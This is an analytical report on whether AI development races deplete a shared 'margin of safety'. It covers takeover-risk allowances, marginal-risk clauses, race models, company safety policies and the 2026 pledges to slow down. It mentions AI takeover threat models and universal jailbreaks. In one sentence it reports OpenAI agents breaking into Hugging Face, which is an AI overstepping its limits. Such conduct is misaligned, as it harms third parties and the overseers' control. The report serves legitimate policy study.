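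*How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closest to a worked-out allowance. Its example assumes that three companies racing at full speed toward AI that outperforms top experts would run a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent, with each company running a risk of about 1 percent a month. The group calls this monthly threshold "enormously high", and per hour it is about 14,000 times the aviation limit. The group chose 40 percent as what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China, so the size of this allowance depends on competition between countries.

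A cap on each company's risk doesn't limit the total. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months create a total risk of 42 percent, and a fourth raises it to 52 percent without any company exceeding its cap. To keep the total at 42 percent, all four would have to reduce their monthly risk to about 0.75 percent. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) raises the same problem for models, since several could each stay below a threshold but exceed it together.

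### Judging each model against its rivals

Without an agreed limit, companies increasingly measure marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be a world without AI or the models competitors have already released. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

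There is some logic to this, because a criminal who can already use the unprotected model gains little from another. But the baseline rises with every release. Suppose each new model is allowed to add 10% to the risk from the models already available. After 25 such increases, the risk is almost 11 times what it was, though each increase looked small. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says companies or regulators need to set a stable limit before measuring marginal risk.

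A company may also change its own limits. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of safety policies, records that one developer changed the consequence of reaching its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Marginal reasoning can excuse every developer at once. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* imagines three developers who each pose an independent 80 percent risk. The total risk is 99.2 percent, and it would still be 96 percent if one developer quit, so each can argue that quitting would achieve almost nothing. Yet if all three quit, the risk would be zero. Each developer contributes a third of the total when risk is measured as hazard, which adds up across independent sources.

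### What if the developers share the same flaws?

The total of 39.5 percent assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that all five developers rely on the same safety method, which in any year either works for all of them or fails for all of them. The total risk is then 1 percent a year and 9.6 percent over ten years, which is just within the limit, so nobody has to cut back. The total would be the same with one developer or six, as long as they all used that method.

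The middle row of this table assumes that half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes:

| Source of each developer's 1% risk | Total over one year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Its own mistakes only | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Half shared, half its own | 3.0% | 26.0% |
| Shared flaw only | 1.0% | 9.6% |

Developers seem to share some weaknesses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), written from an insurer's point of view, lists universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards of many different models, and tampering with data that all developers train on. Other failures would be specific to one company, such as a badly isolated test or the theft of its model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that there are several independent routes to catastrophe, including misuse of a system that does exactly what its owner wants. Solving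 the technical problem of controlling AI would close only one of these routes. The middle of the table therefore seems more realistic than either end, but nobody knows how much of the risk is shared.

All three rows are also calculated as if each year's risk were independent of the others. If the 1 percent instead reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether a method works on very capable systems, each safe year is some evidence that the method works. The ten-year total would then be lower than the table shows.

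### Can anyone measure a fifth of a percent?

To enforce a share of 0.21 percent a year, somebody must be able to distinguish it from 0.5 percent. A good record can't provide that evidence, because developers would need about 1,400 years of combined operation without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the yearly risk was below 0.21 percent. Five developers would take more than 280 years. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can learn from a huge number of flights and from accidents that don't threaten most of the world's people.

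That leaves expert judgment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that its experts' estimates matched those on forecasting platforms within an order of magnitude, but agreement between two sets of opinions doesn't prove that either is right. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, five developers rated at 0.21 percent a year each might have a total risk over the decade of between 1 and 65 percent.

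Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with stricter limits where risk is measured less reliably. To be confident of staying within a shared risk allowance of 10 percent when estimates may be off by a factor of ten, society would have to hold each developer to an estimated risk of 0.021 percent. The AI Futures Project proposes averaging the estimates of several outside assessors, but it concedes that their judgments would be subjective and that companies would pressure them to give low numbers.

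Estimates this rough can still distinguish a developer whose risk is around 1 percent from one whose risk is around 0.001 percent, but they aren't precise enough to divide an allowance finely among companies that are about equally careful.

### Can a careful developer lower the total?

A developer might reduce the total risk by joining the race, whereas a herdsman can't add grass by grazing another cow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this case for Anthropic, the company he runs. Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes. He says they also copy its practices to attract staff, because he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.

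Suppose four developers each run a 1 percent risk, and a fifth joins with a risk of 0.5 percent. The newcomer lowers the total if its example leads the other four to cut their risks by more than an eighth. But if it also makes them hurry, their risks may rise instead. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he isn't a neutral judge, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to settle the question.

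So the number of developers is a poor guide to how much of the risk allowance they use. If Amodei is right, removing the most careful developer could leave the others with less of it.

### Allowances can renew, but people may not survive

Overfishing leaves fewer fish, and carbon dioxide stays in the air, but a risk that doesn't lead to a catastrophe may leave no trace. If a decade at 39.5 percent risk passed without a catastrophe, people would have lost nothing measurable, and they could set a new allowance for the next decade. If the catastrophe did happen and killed everyone, nobody would be left to restore anything. An allowance of risk therefore gives no warning like the one a fisher gets from a shrinking stock.

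Renewing the allowance too freely is dangerous because the risk accumulates. A society that accepted a 10 percent risk of catastrophe every decade would have a 65 percent chance of catastrophe within a century. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed with the host that people might accept a 1 percent risk for one year, but that long-term survival requires the risk to become very low or keep falling. Ord's best guess for the total risk from natural threats to humanity's survival, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is about one in 10,000 per century.

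### Harm that society can absorb

Most harm from AI will probably fall short of catastrophe, but security teams, hospitals, courts and public agencies can handle only so many emergencies at once. This limit exists whether or not anyone sets one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms.

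Suppose a country's security teams can deal with 50 serious cyberattacks a month and already face 40. Each of five AI developers then releases a product that helps criminals carry out six more a month. If only one had done so, the teams could have dealt with all 46 attacks. With all five, there are 70 attacks a month, and the backlog reaches 120 after six months. Even if the extra attacks then stopped, the teams would need another year to catch up.

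This capacity is rivalrous because an hour a team spends on one attack can't be spent on another. It can be overloaded, it recovers with time, and it is hard to stop criminals from drawing on it. In these ways it is more like a fishery than the risk allowance is. The volunteers who maintain curl have already faced this problem on a small scale because of junk security reports.

Shared flaws make developers fail together, which is less dangerous than failing separately when a single failure is enough for catastrophe, but worse when society has to absorb the failures. Teams with room for ten extra cases a month can handle five incidents of ten cases each if they happen in different months, but if all five happen in the same month, 40 cases have to wait. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that many AI agents will probably run on a small number of similar models and so share their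 failures and security weaknesses.

Competition can reduce shared risk by giving companies a choice of AI providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that most companies building applications on AI models keep a backup with another provider, so one provider's failure wouldn't stop them all. But if rivals rush to match one another's releases, the resulting shocks are more likely to happen at the same time.

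Society can also expand its capacity. The International AI Safety Report's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to build a biological weapon, and planning responses to cyberattacks. It describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposal for measuring a society's ability to cope and adapt, notes that AI can strengthen defenses against the threats it creates, for instance in cybersecurity. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to what AI companies contribute.

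Evidence is missing on how much AI already adds to the workload of hospitals, courts and security teams. These institutions also handle other emergencies, and a growing backlog may come from staff shortages or ordinary crime. To show that AI competition is wearing down their capacity, researchers would need to know how many of the extra cases involve AI, and how many of those would have happened with fewer or slower developers.

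## The margin of safety as time to test and correct

The margin of safety can also mean the time that developers and society have to find and fix a problem before it does serious harm. A company that is six months ahead of its closest rival can test a new model for almost six months and still release it first. If the rival moves two months closer, the company has almost four months to test. People who say that an AI race uses up time may mean this lead or the time everyone has left before AI can do something dangerous.

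### Whose time is it?

Only the leading company can use its lead, and it can partly protect that lead by keeping its methods secret and its models secure. A lead is also relative, so when the company loses two months of it, a rival is two months closer to catching up. Losing a lead is therefore like losing market share, and it matters to outsiders mainly if the leader would have spent the time on safety.

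The time society has to prepare is more like a commons. Suppose software companies need 18 months to fix the flaws that a powerful hacking model could exploit. If such a model is 24 months away, they have six months to spare. If competition brings it forward to 12 months, they are six months short, and so are the hospitals, banks and AI developers that run the same software. One hospital's preparations don't leave less time for another's, but any leading developer can shorten the time for everyone. It is hard to stop a developer with enough chips and skill from doing so, and nobody can get the lost months back.

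The arrival date depends on the fastest developer. If one developer is 12 months from building the hacking model and the next is 15 months away, the leader can give society only three more months by stopping, unless its rivals slow down too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries in September 2026. He wrote that slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over China's, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

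Preparation time is hard to measure because nobody knows when a dangerous ability will arrive, and forecasts differ by years. Its value also depends on how people use it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause some people wanted in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a month gained shortly before that point is worth more than a month gained years earlier.

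### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition creates danger when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

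A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams have µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, they choose the same safety level, s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s to it, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5. The team therefore gains by cutting safety if s is above 0.5, and by adding safety if s is below 0.5. At 0.5, neither team has a reason to change, and the chance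 of disaster is 50 percent.

With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time. Lowering s by 0.01 still raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01, but the extra danger now costs it only 0.01 × 0.2. Safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The general formula is

s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

where n is the number of teams.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

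| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these examples, more teams and more enmity increase the danger. Knowledge also increases it, compared with complete ignorance, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win.

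The last column also shows how a lead allows a team to take more precautions. When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable one always wins. It can take precautions up to the point where the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With an enmity of 1, its safety level equals its lead, so a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5, the same team chooses 0.6. The average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so adding rivals leaves the winner less time for precautions.

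But adding teams can make the race safer. When µ is 5, teams differ widely in capability and cutting corners helps less. If e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

The teams in the model choose once, can't make agreements and can't punish a rival that cheats, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model is more useful for showing why a company that dislikes risk might still take it, and what would have to change for it to take less.

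### What rivals know about each other

The finding about information suggests that AI companies should hide their progress, but it depends on two strong assumptions. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the earlier model assumes even the smallest lead guarantees victory and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In their own model of two competitors, a lead makes victory more likely but not certain.

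Competitors who learn that they are far apart can relax, because cutting corners probably won't change the result, but those who learn that they are close may cut more corners. It is usually safer for both sides to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own. The exception is when a small lead almost settles the contest, because the danger from close races then outweighs the benefit.

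The prize determines how decisive the AI race is. A company that releases the second-best chatbot still has customers, so the commercial race is not very decisive. A race to build AI that can improve itself might be decisive if the first company to succeed pulled steadily further ahead.

Emery and colleagues also find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. Losers tend to be weaker competitors who have taken fewer precautions, and each side has a reason to rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

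They illustrate the effect of uncertainty with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. But Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Better information about a rival removes one reason to hurry, but people may have others.

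### Restraint that spreads

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, firms may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. Firms also divide their resources between speed and safety, and each devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and carefully, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

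In the earlier example with two rival fishers, if one cut its effort by two units, the other would do best to add one, because there would be more fish to catch. That would offset half of the first fisher's cut. In an AI race, by contrast, a company that slows down gives its rivals less reason to hurry, so its restraint may spread. This makes an AI race easier to slow than overfishing, provided that rivals believe the company's promise to slow down.

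Competition doesn't always reduce safety in the Chicago model. When there are only a few firms, giving them more resources can make the race safer, because they can then spend more on both safety and speed. The model also suggests that a government project that put safety first could make private firms more cautious. This additional competitor would increase safety only if it actually held back when it had a chance to win.

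### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Companies have made allowances for competition in their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, so the least careful rival's safeguards would set the minimum for OpenAI's.

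Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

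TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that Anthropic had abandoned its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Under its new policy, the company would delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new policy is close to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows.

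These clauses show that companies expect competition to limit their caution, but a company may never use such a clause. Reports of shorter testing are more direct evidence. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had only days to examine new models, down from several months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure for the change. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, and one tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

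OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true, since software can try far more prompts in a week than a person can in a month. Comparing the number of weeks therefore exaggerates how much testing OpenAI gave up. But some problems take people months to notice, and a faster test may miss them. A company without rivals might also have hurried to earn money sooner, so competition may account for only part of the change.

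### Companies that held back

Anthropic was an early example of a company using its lead to work on safety. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. By then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, so Anthropic's delay had not prevented a commercial race from starting.

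In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software before others had similar abilities. On June 9, it launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organizations therefore had about two months' head start.

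Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A model can be that far ahead of the trend without being as far ahead of its closest rival. But if Anthropic did have a seven-month lead over its rivals, it used less than a third of that time for the restricted release.

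OpenAI paused some of its model training in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites preliminary evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its own framework. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, for two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from scores on practice tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller ones continued.

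This pause was short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by September 11, Astra was on the market and so many people were using it that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Companies can evidently hold back for weeks or months without an agreement, but none of these examples shows a company giving up its competitive position.

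### The September 2026 calls to slow down

In July, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for a way to buy time. The final statement has 1,386 signatures. In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui noted that getting them to agree could be difficult. On September 12, the heads of four leading American developers publicly endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours.

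| Who | What he said | Specific promise | Condition or reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the pace at which models improve | Independent evaluators with access like an employee's | Limits on pace require other companies and help from governments |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None reported | None reported |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | The same kind of evaluators, and no stock market listing in 2026 | Welcomed federal safety standards but did not make action depend on them |
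| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct | None reported | The details still "need working through" |

The firmest promise was therefore to let outside evaluators watch, which is different from slowing down. Amodei calls this the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would report incidents and check both training and finished models.

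The other two steps in Amodei's plan were for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of progress, and for their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to agree on, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be much harder. But he argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared this to Cold War treaties that limited the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

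Some people doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls for a slowdown were either an election stunt or a bid to shape regulation in their favor. Berkowitz also suggests that promising restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules.

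The companies had a strong reason not to act alone. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that each feared that if it slowed down, a rival would take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the announcements. Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing did carry a real cost, but the delay didn't slow the development of any model.

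Some of the promises led to action. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord of September 29 recommended similar steps for the industry. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. But *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that those talks had begun earlier, in response to an essay Hassabis published in July.

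A limit on speed came later and was smaller. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. For now, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

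The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how much time such measures would buy. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, its model gives these median delays, with a lot of uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every advance | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
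| 60- to 90-day wait after every advance | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland says this is probably a slight underestimate. A pause in one activity may save much less time than the pause lasts, because researchers can keep making progress elsewhere and apply it when the training run starts.

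Four weeks is also far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, much longer than the American lead over China. If Amodei is right, democracies might be able to gain a useful part of the time researchers need on their own, but if Lifland is right, they can't gain enough without China's cooperation.

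### Does rivalry raise standards?

Amodei argues that a careful competitor can improve the whole industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The spread of safety policies gives his argument some support. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. In September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators almost as soon as Amodei announced them. In both cases, one company's decision seems to have made it harder for others to do less.

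But governments also influenced companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety policies. Companies can copy each other's precautions, but the clauses about rivals also allow them to copy concessions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward safety. He argues that running both races is a bad deal if even the best company's precautions are inadequate. He adds that Anthropic doesn't need to lead to influence the others. Amodei agrees that a company can raise standards without leading, but thinks it has less influence that way. They therefore disagree about whether the extra influence is worth the time that everyone loses.

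OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition also gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A sole developer could test for as long as it wanted, but it might not use that time well.

As with public trust, rivalry helps most when customers can tell careful companies from careless ones. A company that buys AI agents will notice if they delete its files. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested in the Associated Press article carried by ABC News that people could judge success in AI as they do for airlines, by whether planes arrive on time without crashing. But airlines work under strict safety regulation, and passengers hear about crashes. AI customers can't see which developer skipped a month of testing for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a developer that did the testing may win no business for it.

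## When the problem is not a commons

A developer that skips a month of testing can endanger millions of people without using up anything its rivals need. When a candidate fails the seven-question test, the harm may be just as serious, but the usual remedies for overuse probably won't reduce it. A quota on hiring experts, for example, would not train any new ones. The four main alternatives are that people pay too little for a public good, companies harm outsiders, rivals are caught in a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, or employees and employers want different things.

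### How a wrong diagnosis shows

A claim that AI development degrades a commons is doubtful if people can describe the shared resource only as the absence of a disaster. "AI companies are depleting the world's safety" makes safety sound like a stock that can be used up. If the speaker means only that AI companies are making the world more dangerous, it is clearer to say that.

A problem is also less likely to be a commons if nothing would have to recover once the competitors stopped. Cod stocks need years to recover after fishing stops, but two companies that call off an advertising war are better off the same day.

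It can also help to imagine a different industry. This table shows what would probably happen to each kind of problem if a single company did all AI development, or if several companies made an agreement that none of them could break:

| Problem | A single company | Several companies with a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse of a common-pool resource | Usually conserves it | Usually conserve it |
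| Underprovided public good | Pays for what it can profit from | Split the cost of what benefits them all |
| Harm to outsiders | Carries on | Let one another carry on |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Has no rival to fear | Escape it |
| Conflict inside a company | Its employees have nowhere else to go | Their employees still answer to managers |

Models of overuse and the prisoner's dilemma lead to similar conclusions because rivals who overuse a commons, like those in the fishery model, are often in a prisoner's dilemma too.

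### Safety as a public good

Blomquist and colleagues examine AI safety as a global public good. Knowledge about safety is not rivalrous, because when one company adopts another's method for testing models, everyone else can still use it. The benefits of safety work are also hard to restrict, since safety researchers usually publish their work and a safer model protects people far from the company that built it. But the company pays the whole cost of making the model safer and receives only part of the benefit, so it has too little reason to do the work.

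The paper notes that the computing power, funding and talent behind safety work are rivalrous and excludable, but this doesn't make safety a commons. Building and running a lighthouse uses up stone and the keeper's time, but more ships can steer by its light without using it up.

Competition can still reduce the supply of safety research by making inputs such as researchers' labor more expensive. A nonprofit with $10 million a year for salaries can employ 40 researchers at $250,000 each. If AI companies bid salaries up to $500,000, it can employ only 20. The public then gets less safety research, though not because anyone has overused it.

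Public goods also differ in how contributions add up, and Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns. Some depend on everyone's combined effort, like phasing out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Others depend on the weakest contributor, like disease monitoring, because a disease can spread from the one country that isn't watching for it. A third kind depends on the best single attempt, such as a breakthrough in proving mathematically that software behaves as intended.

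Suppose five developers make safety efforts of 9, 7, 7, 6 and 2. The total is 31, the lowest is 2 and the highest is 9. If a sixth developer joins with an effort of 1, the total rises to 32, the lowest falls to 1 and the highest stays at 9. So the newcomer improves the kind of safety that depends on total effort, worsens the kind that depends on the lowest effort and doesn't affect the kind that depends on the highest.

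Like the commons frame, the public-goods frame has the weakness that people disagree about what the good is. Blomquist and colleagues compare four international statements. One treats safety protocols as the public good, another scientific knowledge about AI, and a third the ability to govern AI. The fourth, a report by a United Nations advisory body, names several public goods.

They also warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility can let the few leading companies and governments avoid their own. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". Research into how a model reaches its answers, for instance, may help people both control that model and build a stronger one. The commons frame works best for things that companies can share without making AI more capable, such as procedures for responding to incidents. It also covers little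 of the danger a company creates, since a company can publish an excellent safety test and then release a dangerous model.

### Harm to people outside the company

Suppose a developer can gain 1 by releasing a model early, and the release carries an expected harm of 3. If the developer bears 10 percent of the harm, it loses 0.3 and still gains 0.7 overall, so it releases the model early. Everyone together, including the developer, is 2 worse off. The developer would hold back only if it bore more than a third of the harm.

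The problem in this example is an externality with no shared stock. One developer's early release doesn't stop another from releasing early, and a company without rivals would make the same choice.

Whether several developers would benefit from an agreement to wait depends on how much of the harm falls on the industry as a whole. Suppose five developers each release early, and each release gains its developer 1 and causes 3 in total harm. If each developer bears 10 percent of the harm from every release, it loses 1.5, so all five would be better off with an agreement to wait. If each bears only 2 percent, it loses 0.3, so the five have no selfish reason to agree, even though people outside the industry lose 13.5. An analyst who knows only that "the industry is harming everyone" can't tell these two cases apart.

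Customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to care about harm to others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that all three reasons seem to be weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and they aren't the only people at risk, just as a car with faulty brakes can hit a pedestrian who had no say in which car the driver bought.

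### Games without a pasture

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) ask when AI researchers will follow voluntary ethical guidelines. Despite the title, nobody in their model draws on a shared stock. They simulate 100 people in groups of up to 20. Each person starts with the same amount of money and decides whether to pay to follow a norm. Unless enough members of a group follow it, everyone in the group, including those who paid, may lose part of what they have. People then tend to copy whoever did better.

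This is closer to a public good that needs a minimum number of contributors. A person who ignores the norm takes nothing from the others, but makes the group more likely to fall short of that minimum.

Depending on the costs and risks, almost nobody or almost everybody may end up following the norm. The population can also have two stable outcomes, one in which nobody follows it and one in which some people do, and may spend most of its time near either.

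Small groups cooperate more easily. Suppose following the norm lowers a member's payoff by 0.1, and every member loses 0.5 on average if fewer than half the group follows it. One person's choice changes the result only if the group needs exactly one more follower. If every other member has a 50 percent chance of following the norm, this happens 37.5 percent of the time in a group of four and about 18 percent of the time in a group of 20. The expected gain from following the norm is then about 0.19 in the small group, which exceeds the 0.1 loss, but only 0.09 in the large one.

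LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that guidelines are more likely to succeed if they place little burden on those who follow them, start in small groups, remain voluntary and don't ask for too much at once. People also need an accurate idea of the danger, because the model's players respond to the risk they perceive. They call these results "tentative hypotheses". The small number of companies leading AI development seems encouraging, but a safety agreement among them may fail if even one refuses, and in the model, cooperation is harder when nearly everyone has to take part.

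Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate:

- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone loses little.
- A company that cheats alone gains little.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A small example shows how these factors interact. Two companies each decide whether to test a model thoroughly or rush it out, and the numbers show what the first company gets:

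| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company rushes** | 4 | 1 |

The company does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If they play only once, trust doesn't help, because a company certain its rival will test still gains by rushing. But if rushing while the rival tests is worth 2 instead of 4, the game becomes a stag hunt, and trust matters a great deal. The company should then test whenever it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to test too. If testing alone is also worth 0.5 instead of 0, a 34 percent chance is enough.

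People disagree about which of these games AI developers and governments are playing. *Against racing to AGI* describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side should race whatever the other does. The paper objects that racing may not be in a country's own interest, because it increases the risk of catastrophe and makes an opponent more likely to race.

Letting everyone into a fishery makes overfishing worse, but sharing research openly can slow an AI race. In Gan's model, if every AI company immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, no company could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan warns that in practice publication is delayed, companies would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would also read the results.

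### When employees and employers disagree

So far, this report has treated each company as a single decision-maker. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) looks at the people inside the company. An engineer working on a hiring tool notices that it discriminates against minorities, but fixing it would make the product perform worse. If she complains, her managers may ignore her or threaten to replace her.

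Strümke and colleagues write that this dilemma "does not fit the metaphor of the tragedy of the commons". Society wants ethical AI, the company wants to profit and survive, and the engineer wants to keep her job but would also like the product to be ethical. If she refuses to do unethical work, she risks her job, while society gets most of the benefit. She isn't overusing anything that other engineers need.

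Competition adds to the pressure, since a company that pauses to fix the tool may lose customers to one that doesn't. But an agreement between companies wouldn't protect the engineer from a manager who wants to ignore it. A company with no rivals might treat her worse, because she would have nowhere else to work.

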